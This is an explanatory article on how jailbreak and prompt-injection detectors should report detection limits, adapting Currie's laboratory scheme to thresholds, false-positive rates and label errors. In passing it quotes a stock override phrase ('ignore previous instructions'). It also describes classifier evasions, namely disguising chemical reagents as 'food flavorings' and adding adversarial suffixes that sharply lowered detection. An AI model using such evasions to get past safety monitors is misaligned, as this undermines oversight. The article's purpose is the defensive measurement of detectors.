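# How AI safety classifiers should report detection limits and blind spots

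## Jailbreak and injection detectors, and what a detection limit is

Jailbreak and injection detectors are classifiers that screen the text going into and out of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its rules forbid. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from its user's task. A detector scores each text for signs of these attacks, or of harmful content more generally, and flags it if the score passes a threshold.

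Every detector misses some attacks, and published evaluations often summarise its performance in a single figure. Analytical chemists faced a similar problem with instruments that look for traces of a poison or drug, and they developed rules for stating how much of a substance a method can miss. AI evaluation has few such rules so far. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from an international conference of AI scientists, names metrology (the science of measurement) as an open area in AI risk assessment and states that current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision.

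### From text to flag

Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes how one commercial detector works. Model Armor inspects the prompt a user sends to an application before the language model receives it, then inspects the model's response before the user sees it. The customer decides what happens after a flag. In one mode, the service only logs the event and lets the text through. Google recommends starting with this mode to learn how often the filter would flag text. In the other mode, the service also blocks the flagged text.

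Model Armor inspects each prompt and each response independently, so it can miss harm that shows only when the two are read together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attackers who got a model to write "food flavorings" in place of chemical reagents, so that the response looked harmless when read alone. Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that judges the response in the context of the prompt. To save computation, a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. A false alarm at the first stage therefore adds some computation but does not by itself cause a refusal.

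Detectors usually flag a text based on a numerical score. Meta's documentation for *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a pair of small, freely downloadable detectors, shows a score of 0.001 for "Hello, world!" and 1.000 for a text that opens by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Someone has to choose how high a score must be to trigger a flag. Google lets its customers pick one of three confidence levels, and the lowest catches the most attacks but also raises the most false alarms.

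Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) give a formula for choosing the threshold in *Beyond AUROC*. Let s(x) be the detector's score for a text x, and let α be the share of harmless texts the operator is willing to flag by mistake. The operator scores a collection of harmless texts and sets the threshold τ at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores. The detector then flags x whenever s(x) > τ. With α at 1% and a thousand harmless texts, τ is the score that only ten of them exceed.

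Many detectors come with a default threshold. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors for software agents, the default is 0.5 for every detector tested. That is a natural midpoint for a score between 0 and 1, but users can't tell from the threshold alone how many harmless texts will exceed it.

How much text a detector scans at once also affects how often it flags harmless documents. The Prompt Guard 2 models accept up to 512 tokens (a token is roughly four characters), and Meta advises users to split longer inputs into segments and scan each one. A 40,000-character document makes about twenty segments. If each harmless segment had a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the chances were independent, about 18% of harmless documents of that length would contain at least one flagged segment.

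### Two errors and a ranking score

A detector produces a false positive when it flags a harmless text, and a false negative, or miss, when it passes an attack. To see how the usual figures are calculated from a detector's scores, suppose a developer runs it on 1,000 harmless texts and 200 attacks.

| Score | Harmless texts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 10 | 50 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.9 | 40 | 130 |
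| 0.5 or below | 950 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags 50 of the 1,000 harmless texts, a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 180 of the 200 attacks, so its detection rate is 90% and its miss rate is 10%. (Machine-learning papers call the detection rate the true-positive rate, or recall.) Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts the false-positive rate to 1%, but the detection rate falls to 25%. The detector now misses three in four attacks, yet its accuracy, the share of all 1,200 texts it classifies correctly, is still 87%, because most of the texts are harmless and it flags only 1% of those.

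AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on any one threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. For the counts in the table, AUROC is 0.93, with ties between texts in the same band counted as half. The figure is high because each attack in the middle band outscores at least 95% of the harmless texts, which raises AUROC almost as much as outscoring all of them would. But an operator who tolerates only 1% false positives would miss all 130 of those attacks.

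Real detectors with similar AUROCs can also differ widely in how many attacks they catch at a low false-positive rate. Meta's model card for the two Prompt Guard 2 models, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, reports that the first version of Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.987 on English jailbreaks but detected only 21.2% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model had an AUROC of 0.998 and detected 97.5%. For this reason, Tehabsim and colleagues recommend AUROC only as a complement to detection rates at a stated low false-positive rate.

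Low false-positive rates matter because most of the text a detector screens is harmless. *Passing the Test You Trained On* points out that when a detector screens every tool output an agent receives, harmless outputs far outnumber injected ones. At a 5% false-positive rate, 100,000 harmless outputs would produce 5,000 false alarms.

A detection rate applies only to the test that produced it, even when the false-positive rate is stated. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) found that every method it compared detected between 0.9% and 12.5% of a mixed set of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. At their default thresholds, the two Prompt Guard models missed more than 90% of the attacks. Meta's 97.5% detection rate came from a private benchmark of direct jailbreaks, whereas most of the attacks in the mixed set came from BIPIA, a collection of instructions planted in emails, tables and code. Part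 of the gap is probably due to differences in what the two tests count as an attack. Still, a buyer who had seen only the 97.5% figure could not have anticipated the other result.

### Currie's three limits

Chemists once had similar trouble with the term "detection limit". In 1968 Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), applied eight published definitions to the same measurement, a ten-minute count of a weak radioactive source. The detection limits differed by a factor of nearly 1,000, according to NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, a retrospective on Currie's paper of the same name. Some authors had used the term for the smallest amount a method can detect, others for the smallest amount it can measure.

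Currie separated the meanings and tied each to a stated risk of error. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which sets the field's terminology, adopted the scheme in Currie (1995), *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods, including detection and quantification capabilities*, which defines three quantities.

The critical value settles when an observed result differs from that of a blank, a sample known not to contain the substance. Blanks rarely give identical readings, since instruments are noisy and reagents carry traces of other things. The laboratory therefore measures many of them and computes their mean and their standard deviation s, a measure of spread. The critical value is the level that a blank exceeds with a probability of no more than α, by default 5%. If the results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 5% of them lie more than 1.645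 standard deviations above the mean, which gives

critical value = blank mean + 1.645 s

The detection limit is the true amount that will reliably produce a result above the critical value. Results for a sample that does contain the substance also scatter, so a true amount sitting exactly at the critical value would fall short of it half the time. The scheme asks for an amount large enough that only a small share of its results, β, fall short. With β also at 5%, the centre of those results must lie another 1.645 standard deviations up:

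detection limit = critical value + 1.645 s ≈ blank mean + 3.3 s

The quantitation limit, finally, is the level from which the result is usable as a number and not only as a yes or no. By convention this is the amount at which the standard deviation of the results is 10% of the amount itself, or

quantitation limit = blank mean + 10 s

In *Limit of detection, limit of quantification and limit of blank*, a set of teaching slides for clinical laboratories, Theodorsson calls the 10 "historical and arbitrary" and notes that 5 and 6 are also common.

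All three formulas assume that results are normally distributed, that the spread stays the same from the blank up to the limit, and that the laboratory has measured enough blanks to know their mean and spread well. With five blanks, the multiplier for the critical value rises from 1.645 to 2.132. If the spread grows with the amount of the substance, the detection and quantitation limits rise. In Currie's example, the standard deviation rises by 0.04 for each unit of the substance, which raises the detection limit from 3.29 to 3.52 standard deviations of the blank and the quantitation limit from 10 to 16.67.

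Some laboratories measure the second spread instead of assuming it equals the first. *Development of a candidate reference method for the simultaneous quantification of betaine*, which describes a blood-serum test, took the critical value from repeated injections of five blanks measured on five different days. The laboratory then added 1.645 times the standard deviation of a separate set of diluted serum samples to that value to get the detection limit.

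The detection limit also depends on the conditions under which a laboratory measures s. The Royal Society of Chemistry's Analytical Methods Committee (2019), in *The edge of reason*, warns that most texts take s from repeated runs under fixed conditions. If results drift from day to day, a detection limit calculated that way can be far too low.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a laboratory tests apple juice for a pesticide with an instrument that gives readings in arbitrary units. Many samples of clean juice give a mean reading of 20 with a standard deviation of 2. Each microgram of pesticide per litre adds 5 units to the reading.

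The critical value is 20 + 1.645 × 2, or about 23.3 units. At the detection limit, the average reading is 20 + 3.29 × 2, or about 26.6 units, which is 6.6 above the blank. Dividing by 5 gives a true concentration of 1.32 micrograms per litre. At the quantitation limit, the average reading is 40 units, so the concentration is 4 micrograms per litre. The spread of 2 units corresponds to 0.4 micrograms per litre, which is the required 10% of that concentration.

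Suppose a sample reads 24.5. The laboratory reports the pesticide as detected because 24.5 exceeds 23.3, even though its best estimate of the concentration, 0.9 micrograms per litre, is below the detection limit. Another sample reads 22, so the laboratory reports "not detected". The juice may still contain the pesticide, since this result supports only the statement that the true concentration is below 1.32 micrograms per litre, with 95% confidence.

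People confuse these two limits more than anything else in the scheme. The critical value applies to an observed reading, while the detection limit applies to a true amount, which nobody observes. The detection limit describes what the method can do, and Currie gives its main use as planning, when analysts decide before any sample arrives whether a method is good enough for the job. Analysts who compare a reading with the detection limit are using the wrong number, and in the example they would have dismissed the sample that read 24.5.

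An older convention confused the threshold for declaring a substance detected with the detection limit, setting both at the blank mean + 3 s. Currie calculates that this holds false positives to about 0.15% but misses half of all samples whose true amount equals the supposed limit. The convention is still taught. LibreTexts' *Detection Limits*, a chapter of an online chemistry textbook, defines the detection limit this way and acknowledges that a method will detect the substance at that level only half the time.

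Different fields also use different names for these quantities, which adds to the trouble. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/808* (2021), which covers veterinary drug residues in food animals, calls the critical value CCα and the detection limit CCβ. Clinical laboratories call the critical value the limit of blank.

### Which terms carry over to text

The laboratory definition of the critical value also works for detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues set their threshold at a quantile of scores on harmless text, which is the same definition with harmless text as the blank. The multiplier 1.645 does not carry over, because detector scores lie between 0 and 1 and can cluster near either end instead of following a normal distribution. This matters little, because Currie states that the defining condition is the probability of a false positive, and that 1.645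 s follows from it only when results are normal. For blank results with a skewed distribution, Theodorsson describes a method in which clinical laboratories sort the results and take the 95th percentile, which is the same operation as choosing a detector threshold by quantile.

A default threshold of 0.5 also has a laboratory precedent. Currie discusses instruments whose hardware or software imposes an artificial cut-off. The false-positive rate may then be unknown, and the cut-off can severely reduce what the instrument can detect, but the laboratory can still work out a detection limit. The same is true of a detector whose threshold nobody derived from harmless text.

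A developer who publishes a threshold and its false-positive rate has therefore published only a critical value. A detection limit also needs a scale of true amounts, and the comparison with chemistry is weaker here. A microgram of a pesticide is the same in every bottle of juice, but two jailbreaks of equal length may have little in common. The nearest substitute for concentration is the payload share, the fraction of the input taken up by the attacking passage (the payload) rather than by harmless host text. A developer can vary the share and plot the probability of detection against it. The curve will hold for the attacks and host texts tested, but perhaps not for others.

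The quantitation limit transfers least well. A detector score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance of an attack. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this for a Prompt Guard 2 model on harmful injections hidden in other material. Calibration error, the average gap between the scores and how often attacks occur, was 0.062 over all texts, which would pass an ordinary audit, but 0.907 on the attacks alone, close to the maximum of 1.

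| Laboratory term | Counterpart for text detectors | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | Harmless text | Loose: depends on whose text it is and on what counts as an attack |
| Probability of a false positive (α) | False-positive rate | Exact |
| Critical value | Threshold | Exact, if set on harmless text to a stated false-positive rate |
| Probability of a false negative (β) | Miss rate | Exact for one kind of attack at one strength, loose for a mixed test set |
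| True amount or concentration | Payload share | Loose: equal shares can differ greatly in how detectable they are |
| Detection limit | Lowest payload share from which the detector flags at least 95% of attacks | Loose: holds for the attacks and host texts tested |
| Quantitation limit | Lowest strength at which the score is precise enough to use as a number | Loose: a score is not a measured amount |

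## Stating what the detector is meant to find

A laboratory cannot give a detection limit for an instrument without saying how the instrument is used. Under Currie's scheme, a detection limit or a quantitation limit requires a fully defined measurement process, including the kinds and levels of interference and the method for turning raw data into a result. A manufacturer may quote a limit for the instrument alone, or for samples free of interference, and either figure is valid under those conditions. But a laboratory that also has to extract the substance from juice or blood needs a limit that covers the extraction, because its real performance may fall far short of the published figure.

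For a detector, the definition has to cover at least its version and threshold, how it handles long text, the policy it enforces, the languages tested and the unit tested (for example, a bare prompt or an instruction inside a document).

### The process behind a flag

A detector's version includes any data it uses when it scores a text. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector called MTK, which compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 harmless and malicious examples. They name the exact release of the code and the random seeds that determine which examples go into the bank. When they redrew the examples in the bank and changed nothing else, the detection rate for one kind of attack on the language model Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%.

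The definition also needs a rule for texts too long for the detector to read at once. If the software cuts off the excess, the detector cannot find an attack that comes after the cut. *PIShield* (2025), a study of injection detectors, instead divided long inputs into segments for detectors with short windows, and counted the whole input as malicious if any segment was flagged. Customers may not know which rule applies to them. Microsoft's Prompt Shields detector accepts at most 10,000 characters per request, and TrueFoundry, whose gateway software passes requests on to it, packs text into requests of at most 9,500 characters. Other customers may use the same detector but divide their text differently.

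Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* page lists eight languages in which the company trained and tested the detector, warns that quality may vary in others, and tells users to do their own testing. If a detection limit was measured in English, the report should state that. Microsoft's *Quickstart* guide separates attacks typed by the user from attacks embedded in documents. A detector can be good at finding one kind and poor at finding the other, so the report should give a limit for each.

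### What counts as an attack

In metrology, the measurand is the quantity that a method measures. Detector makers define their measurands in different ways, and sometimes change the definition between versions. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), the page for the first Prompt Guard, describes two targets, injections and jailbreaks. For Prompt Guard 2, Meta dropped the injection label as too broad to be useful. The new models label a prompt malicious if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. This definition covers an order to ignore all previous instructions and write a limerick, but not a plain request for help making a weapon.

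Microsoft also counts attempts to make the model produce encoded output, such as "I want us to only talk in URL encoding". That sentence does not explicitly override anything, so Meta's definition would probably exclude it. If a test set contained many such prompts, Prompt Guard 2 would appear to miss attacks that Meta never meant it to find.

Existing datasets do not settle the boundary between prompt injections and jailbreaks either. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, found that 20 of the 24 attack templates in the Agent-SafetyBench collection were jailbreaks, which target a model's safety training, rather than injections.

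Testers also have to decide whether an attack must succeed to count. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses submissions from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge to attack an email assistant. It labels six outcomes, from the assistant retrieving the email to full success. Only 0.814% of submissions in the challenge's first phase and 0.337% in its second fully succeeded. A miss rate over successful attacks would therefore exclude more than 99% of the emails counted in a miss rate over all attempts.

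### Scales for attack strength

A detection limit also needs a scale of strength, but "harmful intent" has no agreed unit. Besides payload share, the scale could measure the severity of the request or how heavily it is disguised. To replace concentration, the scale needs values that a tester can set, rank and reproduce.

Payload share is the easiest to control. A 200-character payload makes up 10% of a 2,000-character input and 1% of a 20,000-character one. Two testers with the same files will get the same shares if they count length the same way. But the share doesn't show how the payload is arranged. To simulate stronger attacks, *PIShield* inserted the same malicious instruction three times into each long document. A single passage three times as long would give the same share, but separate copies may give a detector that scans in segments three chances to flag the attack.

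Severity is harder to set. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level score, from complete refusal to a fully actionable answer, to grade the model's response, which the tester cannot fix in advance. Testers could grade the request instead, but they may not agree on the grades. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten prompts that an earlier study had presented as violating OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would break no rule. Severity may also have little to do with what a detector looks for, as with Prompt Guard 2, whose definition excludes harmfulness.

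Disguise covers techniques such as role-play and encoding. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak research that shares its short title with the injection survey, compiled 445,752 jailbreak prompts and recorded disguise only as present or absent. A tester can apply a chosen disguise, and can repeat it exactly if it is a fixed encoding. Disguises are hard to put in order because the same one can hide an attack from one detector and expose it to another. Tehabsim and colleagues took 850 harmful requests and added suffixes designed to get past a model's safeguards. MTK, running on the language model Llama-2, detected 11.2% of the requests with the suffixes and 93.5% without them. But a simple detector that flags improbable strings of text caught every prompt in a related set with such suffixes.

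| Scale | Can a tester set it? | Do its values have an order? | Can another tester repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload share | Yes | Yes, numerically | Yes, with the same texts and the same measure of length |
| Severity | For the request, but not for the response | Roughly, within one policy | Only as far as raters agree |
| Disguise | Yes | Within one method at best | Yes for a fixed encoding; less surely for free rewriting |

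The practical choice is to vary the payload share while keeping the request and its disguise fixed, and to name both beside the result.

### Reference samples and labels

Chemists check their methods on certified reference materials, whose composition they know from more accurate methods. Currie also describes standard test data, which are simulated signals with known properties. Laboratories use them to check only the step that turns a signal into a result. Unlike a reference serum, a collection of labelled texts does not decay, and anyone can copy it exactly. But its labels come from people, other models or assumptions about where the text originated, rather than from a more accurate method.

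*PIDS-Bench* (2026) is a test set for injection detectors. Every harmless sample in it is a paraphrase written by the language model GPT-4o mini and keeps the original text's label. The paper acknowledges that some wrong labels or attack-like phrasing may remain. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) combines 17 datasets. Six contain only malicious texts and five contain only harmless ones, so a detector can score well partly by recognising which dataset a text came from.

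When several people label the same samples, researchers can measure how much the labels agree, commonly with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a minimum of 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 where scores decide whether a system is deployed. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. High agreement does not show that the definition is good, because labellers can all apply the same bad definition consistently.

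### Deciding whether a jailbreak worked

Some test sets count only successful jailbreaks, which requires judging the model's responses. Detectors that screen responses need similar labels. Expert review is slow, so researchers often use automated evaluators instead, most of which use another language model to judge the responses.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of these evaluators on two sets of human-labelled responses. JailbreakQR has 400 responses, including refusals, and its three labellers reached an alpha of 0.823. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses, none of them an explicit refusal, and people labelled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks.

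JADES, an evaluator that splits each harmful request into weighted sub-questions, came closest to the human labels. Its accuracy was 92.3% on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on JailMeter-Eva, and it marked 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. JailbreakBench, which uses a single overall verdict, had 85.5% accuracy on JailMeter-Eva, but its precision (the share of responses it marked as successes that were also labelled successes) was only 64.7%. The comparison favours methods that break the judgement into parts, though the same team built JADES and JailbreakQR and may have used the same idea of success in both.

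Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced JailMeter-Eva in *JailMeter* and used it to compare other evaluators with their own. One of these, JailbreakRadar, identified 72 of the 73 successes, a recall of 98.6%, but it also marked 233 of the 257 failures as successes, so its precision was only 23.6%. (The paper's text gives the precision as 29%, but its results table shows that this is the accuracy.) Much of the gap is probably due to different definitions, since JailbreakRadar counts partial help with the harmful request as a success, whereas the human labels require a complete and clear answer. Another evaluator identified none of the successes and still had 77.9% accuracy, because 77.9% of the responses were labelled as failures.

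The choice of judge model also affects an evaluator's results. Huang and colleagues ran the StrongREJECT evaluator with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and it recognised only 25.7% of the successes and had an accuracy of 80.9%. Mu ran it on the same dataset with a different judge model and randomness setting, and its accuracy was 93.0%. A disclosure that relies on an evaluator should therefore also name the judge model and its settings.

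A stricter definition of success can exclude many responses previously labelled as successful jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues checked whether the instructions in a response were correct and in a workable order. They rejected 51.0%, 34.7% and 22.1% of the successes they sampled from three public datasets, but none of those from JailbreakQR. These figures measure disagreement with the original labels, not proven errors. Their method also wrongly accepted 42.2% of a set of answers that models had deliberately made inaccurate. Wu and colleagues note that for some requests, such as how to make a chemical weapon, any answer other than a refusal is a policy failure, even if the instructions would not work.

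Tehabsim and colleagues manually audited 40 responses that count as harmful under HarmBench, another widely used evaluator. Only 3 met a stricter test of actionable harm. Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be from about 2% to 20%, but even 20% is low. They therefore interpret their detection rates as the share of attack prompts caught, not the share of harmful outputs prevented. This is sensible for any detector that screens prompts, because the label then does not depend on which model received the attack.

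### How label errors distort a miss rate

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 samples labelled as attacks, but 50 of them are actually harmless. The detector misses 2% of real attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts, so it misses 19 of the 950 real attacks. It also correctly passes 49 of the 50 harmless texts, but these count as misses because they are labelled as attacks. The developer therefore reports 68 misses in 1,000, or 6.8%, which is more than three times the true miss rate.

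If e is the share of wrong labels, m the true miss rate and f the false-positive rate on the mislabelled texts, then

reported miss rate = (1 − e) × m + e × (1 − f)

The distortion is worst for good detectors, as the following figures show for the same test set:

| True miss rate | Reported miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 14.4% |
| 40% | 42.9% |

This matters for a detection limit set at 95% detection, because the detector could miss only one of the 950 real attacks and still score 95% on these samples.

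Mislabelling can also make the reported miss rate too low. Mislabelled texts may look like attacks, for example because they quote one. If the detector flagged all 50, the developer would count 50 false alarms as successful detections and report a miss rate of 1.9%.

Chouldechova and colleagues derive a similar formula for attack success rates and show how judging errors can distort comparisons between systems. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of errors on each system, the expected measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

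A developer can correct the miss rate by estimating e, but a small check does not help much. If reviewers relabelled 100 random samples and found five errors, the true share of wrong labels could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 11.3%, and the corrected miss rate in the example anywhere from zero to about 5.3%. Reviewing all 68 apparent misses is more efficient, since most of the wrong labels are among them. The reviewers should not know which samples the detector missed, because they might be tempted to excuse its failures. Currie describes a similar problem in laboratories, where analysts who recognise a test sample may treat it with extra care. Mixing the misses with flagged samples would help hide the detector's results.

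### Limits under a disputed definition

One could object that a detection limit is meaningless if people cannot agree on what the detector should find. Two laboratories with different policies could report different limits for the same detector without either making a mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues support part of this objection, arguing that nobody can meaningfully discuss a judge's accuracy without a precise definition of success, which studies seldom provide.

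A classifier's detection limit holds relative to a stated policy and sample set. Chemical detection limits are conditional too, and some apply only to samples free of interference. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly propose that researchers reporting attack success rates should specify what counts as success, which harmful goals they draw from and under what conditions the attacks take place. Two laboratories that publish these details can see whether their results conflict or whether they measured different things.

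A precise definition can still be a poor one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Testers could apply that rule perfectly and learn nothing about safety. The test samples can also come from the wrong population. Currie distinguishes the population a laboratory actually samples from the one it wants to describe, and repeating measurements on the sampled population does not remove a systematic difference between the two. A detection limit measured on English emails may be a poor guide to the limit for Portuguese web pages, however many emails the developer tests.

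The reply therefore works best for narrow definitions. Two testers will usually agree on whether a text tells a model to ignore its instructions, but less often on whether it is hate speech or political persuasion. For those categories, a developer could report separate results for the samples all labellers agreed on and the disputed ones, with the number in each group.

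## Setting the threshold on harmless text

Once a developer has defined what the detector should find, the next decision is the score above which it flags a text. The laboratory procedure for a critical value carries over in four steps:

1. Collect harmless texts that resemble the traffic the detector will screen, and check that they contain no attacks.
2. Score them with the version of the detector that will go into service, using the same rule for long texts.
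3. Choose α, the acceptable false-positive rate, and set the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores.
4. Score a second set of harmless texts, which played no part in step 3, and report the share above the threshold.

The threshold is chosen to give roughly the target rate on the first set, so only the second set can show whether that rate holds for new texts. Berlin (2026) ran this check on card payments in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*. A threshold set on 59,706 legitimate payments to give a 0.01% false-positive rate flagged 13 of 139,315 other legitimate payments, or 0.0093% (95% confidence interval 0.005% to 0.016%).

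The false positive rate also depends on the unit scored. When a detector scores a long document in segments, each segment is another chance for a false positive, so an operator who wants to flag no more than 1% of harmless documents should use whole documents as blanks.

### Why a quantile replaces the formula

Currie's formula, which sets the threshold at the blank mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, is valid only for normally distributed results, and detector scores can be far from normal. Suppose 940 of 1,000 harmless texts score 0.01, and the other 60 have scores spaced evenly between 0.80 and 1.00. The mean is 0.063 and the standard deviation is 0.212. For a 1% false-positive rate, the normal multiplier is 2.326, so the threshold is 0.56. All 60 high-scoring texts exceed it, so the actual rate is 6%. Setting the threshold at the 99% quantile of the scores, about 0.97, flags only ten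 texts, which is the intended 1%.

Clinical laboratories make the same substitution. *Analytical performance of reagent for assaying tau protein in human plasma* describes a blood test whose 60 blank results were not normally distributed. Under the clinical guideline CLSI EP17-A2, the limit is at position 0.95 × 60 + 0.5 = 57.5 in the sorted list, so the laboratory took the midpoint of the 57th and 58th results. In *Tracking Chlamydia and Syphilis in the Detroit Metro Area by Molecular Analysis*, researchers testing sewage for bacterial DNA ranked 96 blank results and took the 92nd. Their blanks included sterilised wastewater as well as pure water, so some resembled the real samples.

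A quantile from a limited sample is still an estimate. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, use a slightly stricter rule that comes with a guarantee. For each new text they compute

p = (1 + number of blanks that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of blanks, and they flag the text if p is no greater than α. With 2,000 blanks and α at 1%, the detector flags a text only if at most 19 blanks score as high. The added 1 counts the new text itself. If that text is harmless and comes from the same pool as the blanks, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of a flag is at most α whatever the distribution of scores. This technique is called conformal calibration. At α = 1% it needs at least 99 blanks, because with fewer it can never flag anything. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of blanks, so the threshold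 from one unlucky set can still do worse.

Tied scores are a different problem because they leave an operator only a few false-positive rates to choose from. When Bista and colleagues asked two general-purpose language models to rate emails for signs of phishing, Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 distinct scores and GPT-4o used 10. With Claude, an ordinary threshold with a 1% target flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails. The conformal rule cut this to 0.8%, but the share of phishing emails detected fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, the rule cut the false-positive rate from 1.5% to 0.1%, well below the target, and detection fell from 88.7% to 56.4%.

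Finer scores recovered some of the loss. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times with some randomness and averaged the results, which produced 105 distinct scores. Detection was then 73.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. A developer whose detector produces coarse scores should publish the false-positive rates the detector can achieve, since a customer who asks for 1% may get 0.1% or 4%.

### How many blanks a threshold needs

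Currie estimates that a laboratory needs about 50 blank measurements to know their standard deviation to within 10%. Estimating a quantile far out in the tail takes many more. At a 1% false-positive rate, 50 harmless texts would produce an average of 0.5 false alarms, too few to locate the threshold.

Berlin gives a planning rule. To know a false-positive rate p to within a relative margin r, with about 95% confidence, a developer needs roughly

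n = 4 / (r² × p)

harmless texts. For a margin of 25% either way, this gives:

| Target false-positive rate | Harmless texts needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,280 |
| 1% | 6,400 |
| 0.1% | 64,000 |
| 0.01% | 640,000 |

Large collections of real traffic will include some attacks. If 10 of 100,000 texts assumed to be harmless are attacks, they hardly affect a threshold set so that 1% of the texts, or 1,000, exceed it. At 0.01%, only ten texts exceed the threshold, and all ten could be attacks. The threshold would then be too high, and the detector would miss similar attacks. Before setting a very strict threshold, a developer should read the highest-scoring texts to check for attacks.

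If reviewers remove every doubtful text, they also discard harmless texts that look suspicious. The remaining texts then score lower than harmless text normally does, so the threshold is set too low. Bista and colleagues point out that confirmed-legitimate emails are likewise not a random sample, because they come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews or customers' confirmations.

### Blanks that resemble real traffic

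Currie asks for blanks that are identical or very similar to the test samples, including the surrounding material and interfering substances, but without the substance being measured. He calls inadequate attention to the size and variability of the blank "the most serious pitfall", because it can lead a laboratory to state a detection limit that is far too low.

For text detectors, most of this variability comes from differences between texts. An instrument's readings of the same sample vary slightly, but a detector will usually give the same text the same score. A developer who collects only one kind of harmless text can therefore miss most of the variation, however many examples they collect. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the same classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a harder set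 of specialist questions.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether a threshold set on curated prompts holds on prompts from real users. They used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set thresholds at a 5% false-positive rate for five detectors on each of four language models. They then measured the false-positive rate on 500 harmless prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot use.

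On held-out Dolly prompts, the MTK detector's flag rate stayed close to 5% in a check on one model. On ToxicChat, it was 11.6% for Llama-3, 23.6% for Llama-2, 25.2% for Vicuna and 27.2% for Mistral. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs exceeded 5%, one of them at only 5.2%.

Some of this could be luck, because a threshold set on 200 prompts depends on the ten that exceed it. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if the calibration and test prompts came from the same pool, the measured rate would exceed about 9% only one time in twenty.

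A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If ten of 200 prompts exceed a threshold, it will flag an average of 11 in 201 new prompts, or about 5.5%. The true rate varies with the choice of those 200 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. Measuring it on only 500 test prompts introduces a further error of about 1 point. The combined standard deviation is about 1.9 points, which puts the 95th percentile of the measured rate at about 5.5 + 1.645 × 1.9 = 8.6%. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 pairs were above 9%, so chance explains little of the overshoot.

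Tehabsim and colleagues checked two other explanations. When they set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts, the false-positive rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the size of the calibration set was not the cause. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed little, so a few mislabelled attacks were not the cause either. MTK's false-positive rate was high partly because its bank of examples includes 300 Dolly prompts. The calibration set left out those exact prompts, but other Dolly prompts still scored lower than real-user prompts, which pulled the threshold down. This doesn't fully explain the result, because detectors that do not use Dolly as a reference also exceeded the target.

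A threshold that is too low makes detection look better than it is. MTK on Llama-2 detected an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve families with the Dolly threshold, but 57.0% with a threshold set on ToxicChat, which brought the false-positive rate back to 5.4%. A detection limit measured at the Dolly threshold would be too low in the way Currie warns about.

Thresholds transferred better between the two sets of real-user prompts than from Dolly to either, but the transfer was still inexact. *SpecGuard* (2026) found a similar pattern in a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. The detector's readings on harmless inputs shifted between chat, mathematics, code and news summaries, but its readings on triggered inputs still differed from these on average. The paper recommends keeping the detector and setting its threshold on representative traffic.

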